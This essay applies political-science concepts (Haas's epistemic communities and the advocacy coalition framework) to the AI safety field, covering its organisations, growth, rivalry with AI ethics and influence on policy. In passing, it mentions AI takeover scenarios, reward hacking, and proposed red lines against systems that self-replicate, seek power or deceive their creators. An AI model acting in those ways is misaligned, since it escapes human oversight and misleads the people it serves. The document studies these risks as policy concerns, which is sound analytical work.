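# AI safety as an epistemic community, advocacy coalition, advocacy network or social movement

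## Who makes up the AI safety field, and why its classification matters

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, funders, policy staff and activists who work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They are most concerned about the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Several governments now run institutes on the subject and employ people from the field.

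Political scientists have four main concepts for groups that try to influence governments on issues like AI safety: the epistemic community, the advocacy coalition, the transnational advocacy network and the social movement. Each has its own account of who belongs to such a group and how the group gets results. Writers on AI safety also use some of these terms, often loosely. The field is so mixed that each term fits some part of it.

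### People and organisations

Some AI safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable AI models, mainly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They study alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer). They have more resources than anyone else in the field, but their employers decide what they may publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about appearances.

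University researchers choose their own topics but have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley is the best-known academic group. Independent research organisations include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates the leading companies' models.

Britain, the United States and Japan were among the first countries to set up government AI safety institutes. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the British institute's stated aim was to test advanced systems and inform policymakers about the risks, while the American institute's was to "advance the science of AI safety". They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively.

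Think tanks such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy work on policy and prepare people for policy jobs. Philanthropies pay for much of the work outside companies and governments. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the main funder of Transformer. Training programmes bring in new people. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI. Supporters of campaign groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI hold street protests to demand a halt to the development of more powerful systems.

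Some of the same people have worked at several of these organizations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later headed safety at the US government's center. Anyone who sorts the field by employer has to decide whether careers like his connect three separate groups or are evidence of a single one.

### Size

Estimates of the field's size are rough. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that technical research grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while all other work, including policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. The non-technical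 share rose from a quarter to almost half, though part of the rise may come from a longer list of organisations.

The post's headcounts are intuitive guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. One reader noticed that the historical figures rose with each revision, and suggested that the current technical count might be too low by 50 to 100%. Counting jobs also leaves out volunteers, who matter far more to a protest movement than to a research field.

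Most newcomers are training for research. According to 80,000 Hours, two organisations that support the field, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that about 2,000 people would go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of fellowships.

Research output has grown as well. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by which time they outnumbered papers on AI ethics. These figures measure interest in a subject, which is broader than membership of a group, because someone can write a paper on protecting a model against misuse without wanting to change government policy.

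### Origins

The field has roots in internet forums, philosophy and philanthropy as well as computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000 and wrote at length about machines that might improve themselves beyond human control. People who took this possibility seriously gathered on LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", who try to reason more accurately by studying their own errors. Many of today's prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings led them to join the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of its only goal, making paperclips.

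Effective altruism brought money and recruits to the AI safety field. The movement took shape at Oxford around 2010 and aimed to do as much good as possible with the resources available. Its early causes included malaria nets and deworming, and it later ranked existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) among its top concerns.

Computer scientists turned the worry into research problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give much of the credit to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Russell founded the Berkeley center also in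 2016.

Most academics still avoided the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently academics regarded it as "very fringe". That has changed, and MATS now gets roughly twenty times as many applications as it did three years ago. But the field developed its own forums, funders and training programmes during its years outside the universities, and much of its research still appears on LessWrong or as preprints, without formal peer review.

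### The difference from AI ethics

AI ethics is a separate body of work on the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions for which nobody is accountable. It grew out of studies of systems in use, including face analysis software that made more errors on some groups than on others. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for the social inequalities that the system reproduces.

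AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics specialists' were within their own field. The fields overlap more than these figures suggest, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and classified 95.4% of them as "disengagement". Most of this is probably ordinary specialisation. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, and the large majority of those came from ethics.

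Critics from the ethics side argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Some prominent safety advocates have given them reason to think so. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that they would not matter once everyone was extinct. Silva and Oduro, who quote the exchange, found that 78% of the ethics papers they classified mentioned direct harms to society, but only 11% of the safety papers did. A complaint about ethics researchers is that their calls for justice or inclusion are often too general for an engineer to act on.

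AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want AI systems that people can understand and audit, and both consider current governance inadequate. The two fields are separate but related, and their members may be allies or rivals on a given bill.

### Causal and principled beliefs

Much of the political science on such groups distinguishes causal beliefs from principled ones, as Peter Haas (1992) does in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on experts and international policy. Causal beliefs are about what leads to what, while principled beliefs are about what is right or valuable and give people a reason to act.

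MIRI's writings contain examples of both. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the institute's claim that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". This is a causal belief, which evidence about how AI systems form and pursue goals could support or undermine. MIRI also holds the principled belief that human survival comes before any benefit faster progress might bring, from which it follows that no company may risk everyone's life. Experiments on AI models could not refute this belief.

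People can share MIRI's forecast without sharing its judgment about the risk, and vice versa. An engineer may agree that no company should take such a gamble but think that current training methods will never produce the kind of system MIRI describes. Another may accept the forecast and consider the risk worth taking.

Haas used the distinction between principled and causal beliefs to sort groups. Members of an epistemic community share both kinds of belief. Members of an interest group or a social movement share principles but have no common account of cause and effect. Members of a profession such as economics share methods and causal approaches but no moral commitment. Legislators and government agencies need not share either kind of belief. By this scheme, researchers who publish AI safety conference papers might be only a profession, and protesters with different ideas about what makes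 AI dangerous would be a movement.

### What the label changes

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy goal. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's concept of an advocacy coalition covers actors of any kind who share core policy beliefs and coordinate over years to turn them into policy. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink describe a transnational advocacy network as actors who work across borders on an issue, with shared values, a common discourse and a dense exchange of information. A social movement is an informal network whose members share a collective identity and engage in sustained public conflict over a cause.

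Law professor Kevin Frazier asked in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (May 2024) whether the field was just a collection of people and institutions with somewhat vague concerns, or "a movement that can mobilize popular support for its aims". He expected the next few months to provide a meaningful test.

A few dozen experts whom ministers trust can change a policy without popular support. So can a coalition of officials, researchers and lobbyists that most voters have never heard of. If the AI safety field is either of these, a lack of mass protests is weak evidence that it lacks influence.

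Who counts as a member of the AI safety field depends on how the field is classified. A protester with no technical training cannot belong to an epistemic community, but is a typical member of a social movement. A government scientist who tests models and never takes part in public conflict is a typical member of an epistemic community, but cannot belong to a social movement. An advocacy coalition can include both if they share core beliefs about policy and coordinate their efforts.

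Descriptions of the AI safety field can depend heavily on who counts as a member. Frazier found the field diverse in nationality and profession, and thought this protected it from dismissal as "an insular and exclusive bunch". Transformer portrays a small, homogeneous community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues share houses and funders know the people they fund. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Frazier included biologists, journalists and philosophers who had raised similar doubts about AI without calling themselves members, while Transformer was mostly describing alignment researchers. Frazier had also held a Tarbell fellowship, so on a broad definition he belonged to the field he was writing about.

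The label also affects what counts as evidence of influence. Frazier saw the field's influence in an AI policy roadmap from a bipartisan group of US senators, which included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. He judged an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development a failure because development went on as before. If the field is seen as an epistemic community, the roadmap is good evidence only if the senators got their understanding of the risks from the field's experts. A student of social movements would want to know whether the letter brought in supporters or changed what people talked about, even though no company stopped work.

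The classification also affects how much deference officials owe AI safety researchers. Haas argued that experts get access to government through their training and reputation, and that members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from a debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. An official who believes this of AI safety researchers has grounds to give their advice extra weight. If the researchers are one coalition among several, it makes sense to hear the opposing coalition too. A movement's claim on a politician depends largely on how many people support it and how strongly they feel.

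For this reason, the everyday words for the field are seldom neutral. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, says that policymakers need help from "the scientific community", a phrase that presents the researchers as expert advisers. "Movement" suggests conviction and numbers, and to a sceptic it can also suggest zeal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to the feeling that someone is trying to recruit you to their religion. Opponents who say "lobby" allege that the field's arguments serve an interest. Both insiders and critics switch between such words. Frazier wrote of the AI safety "community" and the AI safety "movement" in the same article without distinguishing them, and Silva and Oduro do much the same in a paper hostile to the field.

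Even "epistemic community", the most technical of these terms, has acquired opposite meanings. Haas uses it to credit a group with recognised expertise. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied it to AI safety in an ethnography of the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for researchers, draws a warning from their study about a close-knit group with too much influence over policy and too little diversity of thought.

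## Epistemic communities and influence through agreed expertise

Haas argued in 1992 that states often don't know their own interests on technical problems, although most theories of international relations at the time assumed that they did. When governments considered banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they needed specialists to tell them who would gain and who would lose. The journal issue that Haas introduced applied this idea to nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and trade in services, among other subjects.

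### The definition

The members of an epistemic community, as Haas defines it, are recognised experts on a subject, and their knowledge carries authority in decisions about policy. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common:

1. Principled beliefs, which give members a value-based reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs, which members derive from analysing the problems in their domain, and which let them connect possible policies with outcomes.
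3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria that the members themselves set for weighing and accepting knowledge.
4. A policy enterprise, meaning common practices directed at a set of problems, presumably because members believe that human welfare will benefit.

An epistemic community sets its own tests of validity, which outsiders need not accept or even be able to apply. The resulting consensus need not be true. Haas wanted to explain the political influence of expert advice, whether or not the advice was correct. Whether the AI safety field is an epistemic community therefore doesn't depend on whether it is right about AI.

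Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's article. Few identified a community by its four shared beliefs, and most used "epistemic community" as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy. Dunlop also reads Haas as treating the causal beliefs and the tests of validity as non-negotiable. A group that loses either no longer has agreed knowledge to offer.

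### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas described a process whose main parts are uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It begins when officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, and whose outcome depends on what other states do. They do not always notice how little they understand, and they often seek help only after a crisis or shock. Experts can cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming finding that reaches the news.

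Officials then turn to specialists to learn how a physical or social process works and what is likely to follow from each response. They need more than raw data or guesses about another government's intentions.

The experts interpret the problem for officials by explaining its causes and effects and showing how it connects with other problems. They also help a government work out its interests and write the policy. They rule out options they consider unworkable, so officials make the final choice from a shorter list.

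An epistemic community's influence lasts longer if its members take jobs in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes part of routine work. Officials who have adopted this view then pass it on to other governments.

Officials may ask experts for advice because they want to justify a policy they have already chosen, share the blame if it fails, or have a reason to wait. Haas thought that experts consulted for these reasons may still impose their views. But a request for advice is weak evidence of influence. Haas recommended demonstrating a community's influence by identifying its members and their beliefs, tracing whom they advised and when, and working out which options officials dropped as a result. He also wanted comparisons with governments the experts had not advised, and with the periods before and after the advice.

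AI has followed at least the start of this sequence. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had over 100 expert contributors. An advisory panel included nominees of 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The government institutes that test AI models have also given official posts to people from the field. It is harder to establish whether their interpretation of the problem changed what governments did.

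### Why a movement falls outside the definition

Haas set out his sorting of groups by their causal and principled beliefs as a grid:

| | Shared causal beliefs | Unshared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Unshared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

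A companion grid sorts groups by whether they have an agreed knowledge base and a common policy interest. Epistemic communities have both. Disciplines have an agreed knowledge base but no common policy interest. Social movements and interest groups have a common policy interest, but their knowledge base is disputed or absent.

The study of whaling in the same journal issue gives a clear example of each kind of group. Cetologists, the scientists who study whales, formed the epistemic community. The managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were an issue-based lobbying coalition. All three groups wanted to shape the rules on whaling, but only the cetologists based their advice on a shared analysis of cause and effect.

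The grid classifies a group by what its members agree on, so adding people with different ideas about why AI is dangerous can move the group from one cell to another. It works poorly for individuals, because a protester can know the research well and a scientist can join a march.

How one defines AI safety research also affects whether the field counts as an epistemic community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss the simple view that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On this view, the field would be a discipline whose members need not share any moral commitment beyond reducing harm. They find the view appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

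An epistemic community can exist inside a discipline. Haas describes economics as a whole as a profession, but says the Keynesians within it may form an epistemic community because they apply their preferred theory to a definite set of policy projects. Similarly, in AI safety, some of the researchers are the most likely to form one.

### How far the AI safety field meets the criteria

Governments recognise the expertise of some people in the field. Twenty-nine governments nominated panel members for a report led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. Campaign staff, most fundraisers and volunteers fall outside the definition however much they know, because officials do not treat them as authorities on how AI works.

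AI safety broadly meets Haas's criterion of shared principled beliefs, which requires only a value-based reason to act. Everyone in the field thinks that severe risks from AI are important enough to work on, but they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Some safety researchers help to build powerful models at AI companies, while others think that nobody should build them.

Members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs, but AI safety experts do so only within subgroups. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over. Two explicitly rejected it, and some were more concerned about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human power. Seven expected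 the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. These experts all took the danger seriously but explained it differently. The sample was not representative, and it included nobody from MIRI, whose staff are among the strongest believers in the takeover story. The questions were open-ended, so an expert who did not mention a view may still have held it. The interviews are about three years old, and opinions may have changed, particularly on language models.

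Of the four criteria, AI safety meets shared **notions of validity** least well, because its members apply different tests. Some are convinced by theoretical arguments about how goal-directed systems behave, while others want experiments on actual models. Too much reliance on theory was one of the most common complaints in McLean's interviews. Publishing on a forum instead of in a journal does not violate the criterion, since a community may set its own tests.

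Few researchers seem to check one another's results independently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in substance. The sample was very small and coded by one person, and the confidence interval allows for independent checks in up to 28% of papers. A group without routine checks has trouble settling arguments about cause and effect, which it must do to offer governments agreed knowledge.

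**AI safety meets the policy enterprise criterion for research and testing, but not for restrictions.** The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, reflected the priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The 2026 edition covers methods for evaluating systems, verifying that they work as specified, and assessing the risk of losing control of them. Experts agree much less on whether companies should stop developing AI. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, some experts named the campaign for a pause in AI development, and others named the field's support for the leading companies.

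The AI safety field as a whole is therefore not an epistemic community in Haas's sense. A much smaller group of researchers may be one. They advise governments, agree on the main ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and want governments to test for them. Haas expected such communities to be small. He suggested identifying members by looking for names that recur on delegation lists and in the bylines of background reports, then comparing those people's writings and testimony.

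Some members of this group would work for AI companies, which does not disqualify them. Haas cited atmospheric scientists at chemical companies who stood by their findings about ozone even when these conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs. But AI companies review what their researchers publish, so an outsider may have trouble telling whether those researchers would do the same.

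### The withdrawal test

Haas claims that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, and this claim can serve as a test. Dunlop quotes an earlier version, in which the experts "would retract their advice or suspend judgement". They need not withdraw at the first surprising result. They may argue among themselves, often fiercely, and reach a new consensus. They have to withdraw when they cannot resolve the challenge.

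Suppose a group of researchers believes that a certain training method produces models that deceive their users, and advises a government to require that models trained this way be checked for deception before they go on sale. Other teams then repeat the experiments on larger models and the effect disappears. The researchers would pass the test if they told the government that they no longer recommended the rule, or that they had no advice to give until they understood the new results. They would fail if they kept recommending the rule and looked for another reason to have it. Changing their minds privately would not be enough, because the test concerns advice on policy.

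Cetologists can discover that they were wrong about the number of whales, but AI safety researchers are harder to prove wrong because many of their causal beliefs are about systems that nobody has built. Tests on existing models can also be ambiguous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that a model appearing to pass a safety test may itself be evidence of deception. This worry is reasonable, but someone who always interprets good results this way can never find one that contradicts their beliefs. Researchers could address this by stating in advance which results would change their advice.

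AI safety also covers several separate dangers. Evidence that AI systems are unlikely to seek power, for example, would not affect the case for preventing their use in making biological weapons. A researcher who switched from the first argument to the second might be following the evidence or defending a policy they already favored, and an official would have to check the researcher's earlier statements to tell which.

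Some members of the field would have a principled reason not to withdraw if the evidence weakened. If they think even a small chance of extinction is intolerable, they can accept that the evidence is weaker and still want strict rules. This position is coherent, and many people outside the field may hold it. But it bases the policy mainly on a value, so Haas would expect to find it in a social movement.

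### Another meaning of the term

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography of AI safety (2024) is the best-known study to apply the term "epistemic community" to the field. It grew out of work at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which described it in an announcement as an investigation of the field's "epistemic culture", alongside a related project on how people in AI alignment do their work.

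The researchers examined four sites where the field produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice (counted as one site), AI forecasting, AI safety research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the long-term future should be a moral priority) had merged into a single community. Forums and career advisers bring in people who write papers and forecasts, which attract more people. As these people take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas continue to reach public debate despite criticism.

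Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community as one with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This overlaps with Haas's criteria for principled beliefs and notions of validity, but does not require governments to recognise the members as experts or the members to pursue a common policy. The paper opens with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads about AI risk on forums and decides to make a career of it. Under the paper's definition, this student is entering the epistemic community from the first few meetings, whereas under Haas's the student would first have to become a recognised expert.

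The two uses also serve different purposes. Haas wanted to know how experts influence governments, and took their expertise as given. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how a group comes to hold its beliefs and present them as knowledge, so that others can judge those beliefs better. Their findings are good evidence that the field has a common culture, and they fit Haas's interest in how experts spread through institutions. But they do not show that the field is the kind of epistemic community he expected governments to defer to.

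### How much agreement a community needs

AI safety experts may count as an epistemic community despite their disagreements. Haas observed that governments tend to settle a question on political grounds when experts split into rival factions, but the study of nuclear arms control in the journal issue he edited found that a divided group of experts had succeeded.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the theory of nuclear arms control. He concluded that they were several factions with enough common ground to stand together against intellectual and political rivals. The US government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on their ideas. The ideas spread to the Soviet side and ended up in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. According to Adler's list of their contributions,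 quoted in a set of reading notes, *Adler* (2008), the experts worked out a coherent negotiating agenda and bargaining positions, and proposed ways to verify compliance and conditions under which a party could withdraw.

The ABM Treaty's supporters did not even agree on its purpose. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), people who blame war on different causes want different things from arms control: disarmament, stability or an advantage over the enemy. The treaty succeeded because its creators made it serve all three purposes.

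The factions in AI safety could work together in a similar way. A researcher who fears a takeover by AI systems and one who fears terrorists using chatbots can both support government tests of dangerous capabilities, and help design them, without agreeing on which danger is greater.

The comparison has limits. Adler's experts based their advice on shared causal theories and models of nuclear war, which leaders relied on because nobody had experience of such a war. AI safety researchers also advise on an event that has not happened, but they have less theory in common. They may also disagree about the remedy. Testing before release is a sensible compromise for someone who thinks companies can build advanced AI safely, but may look like a distraction to someone who thinks they cannot.

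Expert groups that disagree enough become rivals. Dunlop describes a study of AIDS policy in South Africa in which an epistemic community faced a "counter-epistemic community" that understood the disease differently and prescribed radically different responses. In Dunlop's own research on growth hormones for livestock, expert groups in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and governments used their interpretations to justify different rules. AI safety researchers who disagree are still factions of one community as long as they can give a government the same advice on the decision it faces.

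### A forecast from 2020

The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013) reviewed research on when epistemic communities persuade governments in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, and grouped the findings under five headings. Haydn Belfield (2020), of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used these headings in *Activism by the AI Community* to assess the prospects of activists in AI. He judged that conditions were broadly favourable under all five and made a forecast for each. The right-hand column compares his forecasts with the situation in late 2026.

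| Condition for influence | Belfield's view in 2020 | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Met; the sense of crisis might fade | Still met, and more salient |
| Experts have access to decision-makers and understand the other actors | Met; access likely to continue | More formal, but less secure |
| The policy field is coherent, with respected data and goals that fit existing norms | Met; data likely to improve | Mixed |
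| Experts act early, or in a technocratic phase | Met; the window might be shrinking | Much less favourable |
| Experts are credible and more cohesive than their rivals | Fairly well met; future unclear | Weaker |

Belfield's "AI community" was much broader than the AI safety field and included AI researchers in general, campaigners, non-profit staff and some other technology workers. One of his main examples was the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, for which 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter. Another was the protest by 3,000 Google employees against a Pentagon contract, which the company then decided not to renew. Few of those employees would have the authoritative claim to policy knowledge that Haas required, and Belfield also analysed their success in terms of workers' bargaining power.

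Experts have the most influence when they can set the terms of a debate, or when officials are working out technical details that few others care about. The largest change since 2020 is that AI policy has moved well beyond that stage. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations General Assembly and again during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House.

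Two of these conditions can work against each other. Salience makes officials want advice, but it also attracts politicians and lobbyists with firm opinions. Haas noted that in earlier studies of cooperation between governments, the informal links between officials tended to weaken as an issue gained political importance. Experts probably have the most influence when an issue is important enough for ministers to ask about it but not important enough for them to take charge of it themselves. AI has passed that point in several countries, though not necessarily for every technical question within it.

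The international reports and government institutes have made access more formal, but it also depends on who is in power. Kalish's *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the field's influence in the United States and China, finds that American officials' initial openness to safety regulation gave way to political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate.

The forecast of better data was partly right, since researchers now have far more models to test and more ways of testing them, but a shortage of independent checks makes the data less authoritative than they could be. In Cross's summary, experts are more persuasive on natural systems, such as the environment, than on social ones. Belfield extended this finding to technical systems. That is reasonable for questions about what a model can do, but much of AI policy is about how companies, states and criminals will behave.

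Cohesion matters most in Cross's own theory, in which an epistemic community can be strong or weak. Experts who know and trust one another, share professional standards and take a common position should be more persuasive, even if they started out disagreeing. By this measure, Belfield's broad community has become weaker, because the AI ethics and AI safety researchers he grouped together now seldom collaborate. The narrower AI safety field still has the close personal ties that Cross considers important. Those ties also leave it open to one of the objections Cross records, that experts may be pursuing personal or professional interests.

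### Agreement across borders

Adler's arms controllers were mainly Americans whose ideas reached Moscow later. Other epistemic communities have members in several countries from an early stage, and Haas expected these to have more lasting influence. He saw it as strong evidence of a transnational community when people in different countries worked together on a common policy agenda without material interests binding them.

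The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Western and Chinese scientists, are a good test. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, took part in the Shanghai meeting, which was about the risk that AI systems will not follow human intentions.

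The participants have agreed on specific proposals. In Beijing they recommended "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises these as prohibiting systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, called for emergency preparedness, research on independent verification and a "safety assurance framework". The framework would require developers of the most advanced systems to show their national authorities that the systems would not cross the red lines.

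These statements are the best evidence that part of the AI safety field meets Haas's criteria across borders. They combine a principle, causal beliefs about dangerous capabilities, and a policy. Verification would also give the scientists a common test of whether a system is safe. But scientists who attend a meeting about extreme risks are likely to take those risks seriously already, so the dialogues are weak evidence of what AI researchers in either country generally believe.

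Whether the dialogues influenced the two governments is a separate question. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety, and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The Venice proposals had included incident reporting two years earlier. Haas would investigate this sort of match, but rival powers have their own good reasons to want warning of a dangerous incident, and their officials could have thought of the system without any scientists. Crediting the dialogues would require evidence that participants advised the negotiators, or that negotiators used the participants' arguments.

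Evidence also suggests that governments and experts still see the problem differently. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the consultations before an international meeting on AI in summer 2026, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. If experts had already persuaded governments to see their own interests as the experts do, the two rankings would probably be closer.

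### When to expect influence

Experts should have the most influence when a problem is new and officials have no settled opinions on it and know they need help. Haas thought a community could have an especially large effect when a government regulates a subject for the first time, because early rules shape how officials handle later cases. The experts also need a causal account they can defend, a policy measure their main factions support, and access to decision-makers.

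Epistemic communities also need governments willing to act. Adler and Haas (1992) wrote in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish version of the conclusion to the same journal issue, that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts have developed. A study of economic planning after the Second World War, also in that issue, found that British and American economists could agree only in areas removed from everyday politics.

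This implies that AI experts will have more influence over how governments test models, define a serious incident or judge a developer's evidence of safety than over whether companies may keep building more powerful systems. Officials struggle to answer those technical questions alone, and researchers who disagree about the future can often agree on them. A decision to halt development would impose large costs on powerful companies and affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Haas's theory gives little reason to expect experts to win that argument by themselves, especially while they disagree about it.

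## Advocacy coalitions and long contests between belief systems

Haas's epistemic communities advise governments that do not yet know what they want. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain a different situation, in which people with opposing beliefs fight over the same policy for years. Experts take part in these fights, often on both sides. Much of AI policy now looks like this, because companies, politicians and researchers have firm and conflicting opinions about it.

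### How the framework works

The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, meaning the people and institutions that regularly try to shape policy on one subject in one territory, such as AI in California. Weible and Nohrstedt's *The advocacy coalition framework* counts as an actor anyone who tries to influence a subsystem, including officials, scientists, company staff and journalists. This definition also covers donors.

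Most subsystems have between one and five advocacy coalitions, whose members share policy core beliefs and coordinate with each other. Two rival coalitions can compete for decades, or one can dominate because its opponents are inactive or disorganised.

A scientist who tests AI models, a donor who pays for the tests and a lobbyist who cites them can all belong to the same coalition, but ordinary citizens usually can't. In *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, a review of 45 publications on the advocacy coalition framework, Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) note that people without an institutional role count as supporters rather than members. By this rule, the organisers of a PauseAI protest could be members of a coalition, but most of the marchers would not be.

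The framework divides beliefs into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Basic values that apply to every area of policy | Governments should interfere with markets as little as possible |
| Policy core | Basic positions on one area of policy | The state should make AI developers take precautions before any harm occurs |
| Secondary | Narrower views on rules, tools and administration | An outside auditor should check each developer once a year |

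Policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Its members may disagree about secondary matters, and they will give up their positions on these before they admit a weakness in the policy core.

People cannot assess all new information, so they filter it through their beliefs. They also remember losses better than gains. As a result, they tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, which Sabatier and his colleagues called the "devil shift". This exaggeration helps coalitions form, because people who feel threatened have more reason to work together.

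Organisations coordinate weakly when they exchange information and adjust their plans to a common goal, and strongly when, for example, they draft a bill together and divide up the work of getting it passed. Even a large group of people who share an opinion is not a coalition if they don't coordinate in either way.

Coalitions use six kinds of resources to compete: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, people they can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. The AI safety field has always been strongest in information. Legal authority matters most, and a coalition gets it mainly by having members or allies in public office. This is one reason both sides of the AI debate spend money on election campaigns.

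Some actors care more about keeping a conflict under control than about winning it. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith called them policy brokers. A governor, a civil servant or a respected academic may play this part. Researchers have to identify brokers by what they do, not by their job titles.

Policy can change in four ways:

- **External events** start outside the subsystem. Elections are a typical example, and the 2026 midterms were one for American AI policy.
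- **Internal events** happen within the subsystem, as when an AI model causes a serious accident. People are more likely to blame those in charge of the policy after an internal event than after an external one.
- **Policy-oriented learning** is a lasting change in people's beliefs or intentions as a result of experience.
- **Negotiated agreement** is most likely in a "hurting stalemate", when both sides find the present situation unacceptable and neither has anywhere else to pursue its goals.

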